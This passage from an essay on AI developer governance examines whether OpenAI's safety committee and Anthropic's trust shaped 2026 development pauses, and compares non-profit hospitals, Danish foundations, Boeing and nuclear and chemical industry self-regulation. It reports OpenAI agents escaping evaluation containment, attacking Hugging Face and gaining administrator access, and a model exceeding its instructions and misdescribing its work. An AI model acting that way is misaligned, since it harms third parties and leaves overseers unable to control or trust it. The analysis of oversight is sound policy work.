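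No committee could have acted on the signs in May, because nobody at the company had recognised the danger. But by 27 June, someone had considered stopping the evaluation and decided against it. The committee would then have had two weeks to question that decision, enough time even for part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone told the committee about the decision or about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its agents.

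OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation of the attack. The committee could then find out why the warnings went no further, but it has no known staff of its own, so it has to rely largely on the people whose decisions it is reviewing.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet tested the claim, and many of the incidents may have been minor. Still, a committee that knew about only the most famous incident would have known little about how often the company's safeguards failed.

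### The dispute over the preparedness team

A committee without its own staff depends on the company's specialists to assemble the evidence. OpenAI's preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams (relayed in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

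OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, and they disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin's original article objected that no single team now had a full view of the risks. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain can still put that view together, but the committee then depends heavily on what one manager chooses to pass on. A danger that spans two subjects, such as a model that improves its own hacking skills, might also go unaddressed because neither subject's leader takes responsibility for it.

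### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October the SSC heard from three people outside the management chain, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote to the SSC, the internal Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, arguing that the dismissals had left colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

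All three had done work relevant to oversight. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July attack, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable.

They used the letter to answer several allegations:

- **A leak to the press.** All three denied being the source of an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.
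- **Contacts with outsiders.** Korbak and Balesni said they had stayed within the rules as they stood at the time. Balesni said he had coordinated his work with board members and senior executives.
- **An executive's email.** Wang said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes.
- **A memo at board level.** They had heard rumours that they had shared one, but said nobody at OpenAI had ever put this to them.

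This is only the employees' side. A company can have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, even if they do important safety work, and OpenAI may have had evidence that the letter does not address. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, an employee who isn't sure why the three lost their jobs may decide not to call a director about a worrying test.

Balesni's account suggests that safety staff sometimes spoke to directors directly, which could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection that critics need with a rule in Toyota's factories that lets any worker pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished. The three employees made a more modest request for clear rules on working with outside organisations and a public promise that staff could still raise concerns.

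They also asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the promise. Apollo, for example, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

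It is unclear how the SSC responded to the letter.

### The test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say publicly who inside the company can stop a dangerous system. They think a useful answer must name the person who decides and include a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that the company has used or tested in front of independent observers. They also want any company that has never tested its stop to admit it.

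OpenAI's managers pass part of this test. They stopped work several times, gave dates for the most important steps and said that one pause lasted two weeks. But OpenAI published its August announcements under the company's name, without saying who had made the decisions. Jain explained why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, but not who decided to hold it back. No independent observer is known to have watched any of the stops.

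The SSC has a named chair and a count of its formal requests (two), but no dates. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not accept a committee as the named decision-maker, because its members can all avoid blame for what it does.

Anthropic's managers have also used a stop and given its approximate length. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is harder to assess. Anthropic intends it for extreme events, so the trustees could have been doing their job even if they had no part in the August stops. A trustee might also have called a director and changed the plan without leaving a public record.

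Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score. Frequent stops can mean that overseers are alert, or that the company keeps letting problems grow until it has to stop. OpenAI's record from July to September probably shows some of both. Rosenbacke's group thinks the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary. Kolter's "many other times" is the closest either company has come to giving such a number, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

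### Did the managers act because of the bodies?

OpenAI's managers may have stopped work partly because they expected the SSC to insist on it. Designers of such bodies hope to influence companies this way, and Kolter's testimony gives the idea some support. A manager who has seen the committee delay two releases has reason to expect it to request a third delay. Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, less than three weeks before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but his arrival can't explain the August stops.

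OpenAI did not mention the committee or any board in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. This is slight evidence that the committee did not prompt the stops. Suppose there was initially a 50% chance that it did, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would credit it if so. After one announcement that doesn't mention the committee, the probability that it prompted the stops falls to 33%. The other two announcements add little, because the same company wrote all three in the same style.

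We would also expect this silence given OpenAI's procedures. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders decide on safeguards and the SSC oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also gives the committee an oversight role. Managers would therefore normally announce a stop whether the committee had demanded it, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

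Managers had strong reasons of their own to act in August, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. An ordinary board would probably have wanted to stop that too. The framework also required stronger safeguards during the development of any model with critical capabilities, even one OpenAI did not plan to release.

The law probably did not force OpenAI to pause the Astra work. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework. But Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI wrote a separate, weaker framework in May 2026 to comply with that law, and left out the commitment to stop development at the critical level. If that is right, OpenAI could have continued the Astra work without breaking the framework that California could enforce.

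Outside pressure could have mattered in other ways, although the government seems not to have ordered OpenAI to delay Astra. A White House official said the company had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Pressure also came from inside OpenAI, where 394 employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

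The November agreements with outside assessors show how hard it is to tell whether a decision came from judgement or pressure. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under a White House accord. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced the company to act, while Zvi wrote that no one was forcing it to do anything.

OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of its mission's influence than it first appears. Jain said the model was less prone than its predecessors to giving up on difficult tasks, and that this persistence had to be traded off against staying within its authority. Customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and describes its work inaccurately, so a company with no mission body might have made the same choice to protect its reputation.

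Managers' own judgement after a frightening incident seems the most likely main cause of the August stops. Anthropic's stops support this explanation, because the two companies have very different governing bodies, yet both stopped risky work in the same summer after similar incidents. This is only modest evidence, since both have mission bodies. The autumn decisions are harder to attribute, because by then Christiano had joined the SSC and pressure from officials and staff had grown.

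The public mostly cannot tell whether the bodies were idle, and this problem is older than the stops of 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto on important steps such as pausing development. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75%, so companies could already have written clearer rules.

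### What disclosure would settle

For each stop, OpenAI could publish who first proposed it, who decided, and when the SSC first heard about it. If, for example, the record showed that the committee asked for a pause in Astra work on 3 August and managers agreed on 7 August, the committee would deserve much of the credit. If its members were instead told by email on the evening of 7 August, the managers evidently acted without them. The dates would not show whether managers had acted on what they expected the committee to want, but messages or draft plans from the days before might.

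Details of Kolter's two requests would be even more useful, because a committee matters most when it wants something the managers don't. OpenAI could name the models and give the committee's reasons, the managers' planned release dates and the actual ones. Both models are probably old enough that this would reveal little to competitors. The company could also say whether anyone told the committee about the advice of 27 June. The 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to report annually on its mission, and Not For Private Gain asked it to cover the committee's role in the first report.

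Anthropic could do something similar for its trust by saying whether the trustees knew about the August stops beforehand, whether they had asked for information about the incidents, and whether any director changed position after speaking to them. A statement that the trustees had played no part would also be useful.

Directors may speak less freely if they expect the full record to be published, and an employee who challenges a launch may want to stay anonymous. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an independent supervisor read the whole record while the public sees a summary of who decided, whether anyone objected and what happened. The assessors now working at OpenAI could not easily take on that role, because their present agreements mainly cover how the models behave and how well the company monitors them.

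A court may obtain some of these records first. Bonta blamed the July attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety when he announced his suit, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His complaint names both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, so the state's lawyers could ask what the Foundation's committee knew. They say OpenAI has so far answered their subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that it had been open about the incident and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. An early settlement could keep the committee's records private.

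## Whether non-profit ownership and board design change conduct in other industries

Only two frontier developers have mission bodies, and neither has had one long enough to show whether such bodies change what a company does. The sample is far larger in health care, where just under two-thirds of general hospitals in American cities are non-profit and work alongside for-profit and government hospitals that do the same job. Researchers have also studied companies owned by foundations and companies with a legal public purpose. The most instructive case for board safety committees is a single company, Boeing.

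### Deaths and staffing under different owners

*A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality* (Ferguson, 2002), written for a Canadian Senate committee, reviewed the best-known comparison of deaths in for-profit and private non-profit hospitals. The meta-analysis pooled 14 sets of American results for adult patients, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s. After adjusting for differences between patients, it found that the risk of death was 2% higher in for-profit hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 50 of every 1,000 patients died in the non-profits, about 51 would die in the for-profits. Six of the 14 results significantly favoured non-profits and one favoured for-profits. A separate study of 1.6 million births found a larger gap of 9.5%.

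Nobody assigned these patients to hospitals at random, so sicker patients may have gone to one type of hospital more than the other, and the administrative records behind the studies describe illness only roughly. Two of the studies also adjusted for staffing, such as the number of pharmacists per bed, which reduced the gap in deaths from 6% to 4% in one and from 3% to 1% in the other. Managers decide how many staff to employ, so part of the gap may well come from their choices. The difference in staffing has persisted. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses in for-profit hospitals considered their staffing unsafe, against 54% in non-profits, although the for-profits had much higher operating margins.

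Nursing homes are closer to the situation Hansmann had in mind, because a frail resident can rarely check the care or move elsewhere. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured the non-profits in 40 of the studies and the for-profits in only three. Non-profit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff, and the odds that a resident had pressure ulcers were 9% lower. They also seemed to restrain residents less and break fewer regulations, but those differences could have been due to chance.

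The more recent Australian study *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* also found that residents of for-profit homes had a higher risk of death, by 13% in big cities and 17% in nearby regional areas, though they went to emergency departments no more often. These gaps are much wider than the 2% for hospitals. Hansmann's theory would predict this if care homes are harder to judge than hospitals, but the studies differ in country, period and method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

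Non-profit nursing homes may provide better care partly because they charge more. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used compulsory audits of all 10,168 German homes. For-profits did worse in five of six categories of quality, but they charged about 10% less. If higher prices fund the better care, the difference in quality doesn't necessarily show that non-profits are resisting a temptation to cut care for profit.

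In other kinds of care the gap disappears. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar death rates at the two types of American clinic between 1998 and 2003. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that 6.26% of American heart-attack patients died during their first stay in for-profit hospitals, compared with 6.53% in non-profits, though the for-profits' patients were readmitted more often. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014) reviewed existing reviews from across the field. According to *Comparing public and private providers*, nine were good enough to use, and these showed higher mortality and higher payments at for-profits but no significant difference in quality or efficiency.

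Non-profit ownership probably does some good on average, but the effect is usually small. An effect that small would be impossible to detect at an AI developer, since researchers needed data on about 38 million hospital patients to find a 2% difference in deaths. Even if a mission body halved a developer's yearly risk of a catastrophic loss of control, from 2% to 1%, the chance of seeing no catastrophe at two such developers over ten years would be about 82%, compared with 67% if the bodies did nothing. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the bodies worked. Hospital managers can also learn from last year's deaths and correct their mistakes, but that kind of learning doesn't help with a harm that happens only once.

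### Owners in a hurry

For-profit owners also differ from one another. Private equity firms buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within several years. Using records from 2000 to 2017, Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied how patients fared after such firms bought American nursing homes (*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, 2024). Because so many of the other homes were also for-profit, the researchers could separate the effect of private equity from that of an ordinary profit motive (Tradeoffs, *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality*, 2021).

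The homes tended to take healthier patients after the purchase, which lowered their death rates regardless of the quality of care. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used distance as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects which home a patient enters but should not otherwise affect the patient's health. People tend to choose a home nearby, so the researchers could compare patients who ended up in different homes largely because of where they lived. They found that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay patients by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell, which helps to explain the deaths. An earlier version of the research, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, put the increase at 10% and calculated that it amounted to 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

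The figure applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and results from other settings are mixed. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, compared 66 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 290 similar ones. The purchased hospitals' share of local births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 12%. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 25.4% rise in harmful events such as falls and infections among older patients after private equity firms bought hospitals. But Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought family doctors' practices, and a small drop in emergency visits. Research on nursing homes is also limited.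 *Care or Profit?*, a review by Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025), found only 12 studies that met its criteria.

The nursing-home result matters for AI because both groups of owners wanted profit but differed in how strongly and how soon they wanted it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have profit-seeking investors, so it may be more useful to ask when those investors need their money back and how much debt each company carries than whether a non-profit appears somewhere in its structure. The comparison is loose, since a nursing home can raise its profit quickly by cutting nurses, whereas an AI developer that cut its researchers would soon fall behind. For an AI developer, the equivalent of cutting nurses would be skipping safety tests for lack of time.

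### Non-profits with for-profit neighbours

In the early 1990s California began paying hospitals extra for treating large numbers of poor patients. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, used this change to compare the motives of different owners. Non-profits responded to the money just as strongly as for-profits did. More altruistic hospitals should have reacted less, because they would already have been treating poor patients, so Duggan concluded that the people running non-profits were no more altruistic than those running for-profits. Government hospitals behaved differently because the officials who covered their losses could also take away their gains. The extra spending did not improve the health of the poor.

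In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan found that non-profits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more to the payments than other non-profits did. They were not shorter of money, so he attributed the difference to competition. The make-up of their governing boards also varied with the local market, in a way consistent with the idea that nearby for-profits make non-profits more interested in profit. This is relevant to AI developers because a non-profit hospital's board, like Anthropic's trustees, typically chooses its own successors. Its members may come to believe that the organisation needs people who know how to compete, and gradually change the board as they fill vacancies.

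The most detailed evidence on competition comes from Horwitz and Nichols (2007). *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* examines which of 45 medical services each general hospital in American cities offered between 1988 and 2005, and sorts the services by profitability. It counts a market as high in for-profits if for-profit hospitals had more than 15% of it, and low if they had less than 10%. The table shows how much more or less likely a non-profit was to offer four of the services in a high market than in a low one, adjusted for the hospital's size and the local population.

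| Service | Usual profitability | Difference in high for-profit markets |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | High | +4.8 percentage points |
| MRI scanning | High | +5.8 percentage points |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | −5.9 percentage points |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | −6.0 percentage points |

Home health care provided a further check because it was lucrative from about 1993 until a 1997 law cut the payments. Non-profits with many for-profit neighbours were more likely than other non-profits to offer it while it was lucrative, and they pulled back more sharply afterwards.

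Budget pressure can produce this pattern. Suppose a non-profit hospital earns $6 million a year from heart surgery and spends all of it on a psychiatric emergency room that loses money. A for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes half of the heart patients. The non-profit is now $3 million short, so it has to shrink the emergency room or look for more patients who pay well, even if its managers care about psychiatric patients as much as before.

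Horwitz and Nichols used the pattern to test what non-profit hospitals are trying to achieve. The data fit best with hospitals that want to provide as much care as possible themselves, and therefore seek more revenue when a competitor takes some away. Two other theories did not fit well. If non-profits had the same goals as for-profits, the type of hospital nearby should not affect what they do. If they wanted to meet the needs of the whole community, they should offer more unprofitable care where for-profits are common, because for-profits leave more patients without it. Horwitz and Nichols could not rule out a mixture of motives.

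One objection is that for-profit hospitals may choose cities where heart surgery pays well, and every hospital there would then offer more of it, whoever owns it. Horwitz and Nichols controlled for age, income, education and many other factors, and got similar results when they classified each market by its mix of owners in the first year they observed it. A stricter test, which looked only at changes within each city over time, gave weak support for their finding. But the mix of owners in a city changes slowly, so that test had little variation to measure.

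Non-profit and for-profit hospitals still seem to behave differently when they compete. In *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011), Horwitz and Nichols found that rural non-profits were more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and responded less to changes in a service's profitability. But the non-profits also shifted towards profitable services when they had more for-profit competitors. Competition may also reduce waste. Kessler and McClellan, whom Horwitz and Nichols cite, found that non-profits in areas with for-profit hospitals spent less on heart patients.

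A mission "to benefit humanity" resembles the second theory, in which an organisation cares about the total amount of good done and not only its own share. A developer that took this mission literally would add precautions when its rivals dropped them, at least where doing so could reduce the overall danger. On average, the hospitals did the reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that they must stay at the frontier to serve their missions, which is uncomfortably close to the reasoning of a hospital that wants to treat as many patients as it can. If so, a long safety evaluation is like the psychiatric emergency room, a service the organisation values but has to pay for out of other revenue.

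The pressure on AI developers could well be greater than on hospitals. Horwitz and Nichols saw effects once for-profits passed 15% of a market, whereas most of the leading AI developers have no mission body. A new model can also take the lead in weeks, while a new hospital takes years to build. On the other hand, AI developers can cover losses with investors' money for a long time, unlike a hospital that has to break even. This eases the pressure until the investors want something in return.

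A company with less competition would have more room to spend on caution, but it might not do so. Eleven years of data on hospital competition show no sign that non-profits gave more charity care as they gained market power, or that they differed from for-profits in this respect. Plans that depend on a careful AI developer first building a large lead face a similar risk, because the developer would be able to delay but might choose not to.

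Horwitz and Nichols describe a more hopeful theory from the economist Richard Hirth, in which trustworthy non-profit hospitals drive out for-profits that charge high prices for poor care, so quality rises even among the remaining for-profits. This would support Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But they also cite research showing that for-profits give less charity care where non-profits give more. Competitors seem to copy what attracts customers and leave expensive duties to those willing to perform them.

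### Foundations that own companies

Denmark has more experience than most countries with a structure like OpenAI's, because foundations control several of its largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well for their shareholders as other listed companies did.

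This is good evidence that a company can make money for decades without profit-seeking owners in control, but weaker evidence that foundation ownership is the reason. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the foundation-owned companies in the comparison had already survived their riskiest stage. If half of all companies fail in their first ten years and founders only give away those that survive, foundation-owned companies will last longer than average even if the foundations do nothing.

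A stable, patient owner can also take large risks. Carlsberg's foundation long had to own more than half of the company's shares. In 2007 it relaxed that rule but kept a majority of the votes, and the next year Carlsberg joined Heineken in buying the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle for £7.8 billion. The purchase gave Carlsberg full control of Russia's largest brewer, which the Russian state seized in 2023.

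Novo Nordisk is a more direct example of a foundation using its removal power. Its foundation holds a little over a quarter of the shares and about three-quarters of the votes. In 2025 the company was losing ground to Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss medicines, and its share price had collapsed. The foundation wanted to replace most of the board quickly, but the board wanted a more gradual change. In October the chair and the other independent directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, took over as chair. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the foundation won easily, and it used its victory to make the company compete harder. Other shareholders largely shared the foundation's interests, so they had little reason to fight it.

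In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen studied about a hundred Danish companies owned by foundations. The companies performed better financially when the foundation was more distant from the business, for example when different people sat on the two boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors at a distance judge the company as an owner would, while directors who also help to run it tend to defend their own decisions. The study didn't measure safety, but an OpenAI director who has approved a launch plan on one board is likely to find it just as hard to question it on the other.

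The greatest difference between the Danish companies and AI developers is how much outside money they need. A brewer or an established drug company can fund most of its growth from its own profits, so its foundation rarely has to turn to outside investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares. Carlsberg's foundation loosened its own rule for a purchase that cost far less than that.

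### Companies with a public purpose in law

In June 2020 the French food company Danone became the first listed company to adopt a new legal status, the *société à mission*. Shareholders approved adding social and environmental goals to its articles of association, with more than 99% of votes cast in favor. The law also required a mission committee to monitor progress. In March 2021 the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, had campaigned against him because Danone's shares had done worse than those of competitors such as Nestlé.

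The mission committee could report on whether Danone was pursuing its goals, but it had no say in who ran the company. Shareholders had voted for the mission almost unanimously when it had no visible cost to them. Danone kept its legal status, and Faber's critics complained about his management, including a reorganisation that threatened up to 2,000 jobs, so his removal doesn't show that the funds defeated the mission. It does show that a legal purpose gives little protection to its strongest supporter. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both have a formal role in choosing directors, which the French committee lacked.

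Etsy, an American online market for handmade goods, became a certified "B Corp" in 2012, after the non-profit B Lab checked its treatment of workers, the environment and the community. B Lab also required certified companies to become public benefit corporations where the law allowed it. It could withdraw its label from Etsy but had no power over the company's decisions. Etsy listed its shares in 2015 as an ordinary company. In 2017, under pressure from an activist investor, its board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. That November, Etsy said it would let the certification lapse rather than change its legal form.

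Danone and Etsy are famous because investors won, so their cases don't show how often investors win. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) more systematically examines the terms of more than 100 company sales to private equity firms. The sales took place in American states whose laws allow directors who are selling a company to consider employees, customers and local communities as well as shareholders. Directors negotiated higher prices for shareholders, and often payments or continued jobs for executives, but obtained almost nothing for anyone else. Few secured limits on job losses after the sale.

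This supports Brian Israel's point that being free to consider the public does not give directors a reason to do so. The directors had that freedom when it could have mattered most, and hardly used it. PBC directors' duty to balance interests is somewhat stronger, but companies may not comply even with a plain legal requirement. Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) looked at 100 companies in states where benefit corporations had to publish an annual report on the good they did, and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. Most were small companies that nobody was watching, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic.

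### Boeing's safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents an automatic system pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor gave a faulty reading. Shareholders sued the directors for failing in their duty to monitor. In 2021 a Delaware court described a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to the board. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. The suit settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

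In August 2019 Boeing's board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, manufacture and operation of its aircraft. The committee's first chair was a retired admiral who had commanded submarines. The company also set up a safety organisation that brought together staff from different divisions. On paper, these changes fixed nearly everything the court later criticised.

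On 5 January 2024, more than four years later, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX 9 minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts had been missing when the aircraft left the factory. Workers had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, but no one recorded this, so no one inspected the panel after they closed it. The investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers adequately. A month after the accident, experts conducting a review that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture very differently, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

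The committee may still have been useful. It may have prevented accidents that we will never hear about, and a board cannot inspect individual bolts. Companies also tend to create such committees after a disaster, when they are already in trouble, so simply comparing companies with and without them would make the committees look harmful.

Boeing's directors could have discovered the first of the company's two failures more easily than the second. The nose-down system was a single design decision that many engineers knew about, and directors could have asked how it would behave if a sensor failed and learned the answer before the aircraft flew. The missing bolts were one lapse among millions of routine tasks, and nobody had written it down, so managers had nothing to pass on. A committee at an AI developer can similarly examine a major new model before its release. It is much less likely to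 notice one badly contained evaluation among thousands, such as the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, unless the staff who run the evaluations record what goes wrong and feel safe reporting it.

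## Whether industry-wide bodies have restrained competitors

A company whose board holds back a risky model may lose customers to a rival that releases one. If a single body covered every competitor, none of them could gain by being the least careful. Companies and scientists have tried this in nuclear power, chemicals and genetic research, with very different results. The arrangements differed in who could stay out, who inspected the members, what happened to members who fell short, and what the government could do if members ignored the rules.

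### Nuclear power's inspectors

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That December the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of chief executives from the companies it inspects.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. About a third of each 20-person team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks at the site, and the whole inspection took five or six weeks.

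INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. At a private meeting once a year, its president told the 26 chief executives every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. A site graded 5 had to shut down, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the chief executives' involvement and to harsh but private reviews.

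The industry's mutual insurer also charged less to cover sites with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, which none had ever tried to do. A utility could hardly run a reactor without insurance, so membership was formally voluntary but effectively required.

INPO showed its influence at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where its inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems in 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the restart plan submitted by the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's criticism carried weight because the NRC had the power to close the plant, which INPO lacked.

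Rees considers this self-regulation a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO. The title refers to the industry's shared interest in safety, since one company's accident could ruin the others. INPO and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission still work together, and they jointly prepared the Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan in January 2026, according to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

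American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident, and more than 90% of the time by 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Nearly every company joined at once, so researchers have no outside group to compare them with. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

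INPO also never had to ask its members to sell less. A well-run reactor is safer and produces more electricity, so caution was mostly profitable. Utilities faced little competition, so one that closed a reactor for repairs usually kept its customers, whereas a frontier developer that delays a model might lose customers within weeks. Although INPO is good evidence that companies can inspect one another thoroughly, it is therefore weak evidence that they can slow one another down.

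### Chemical companies without an inspector

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the American public mostly did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry suffered. In 1989 its main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to take part in a programme called Responsible Care.

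The programme listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistently ignoring the rules, but it never did so in its first decade.

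Companies could also stay out of the programme, which made it easier to study. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and line of business. Finally, they combined each company's plant scores and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

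Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a smoke screen by making careless companies look careful.

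But companies may have joined because they were already finding it hard to reduce pollution, in which case their slow progress would be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raised this objection in an early draft of their study. They also doubted the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

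Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining, as the nursing-home researchers did with distance. For example, if local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, for a reason unrelated to its own pollution. Using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution fell by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it easier to cut pollution in Louisiana.

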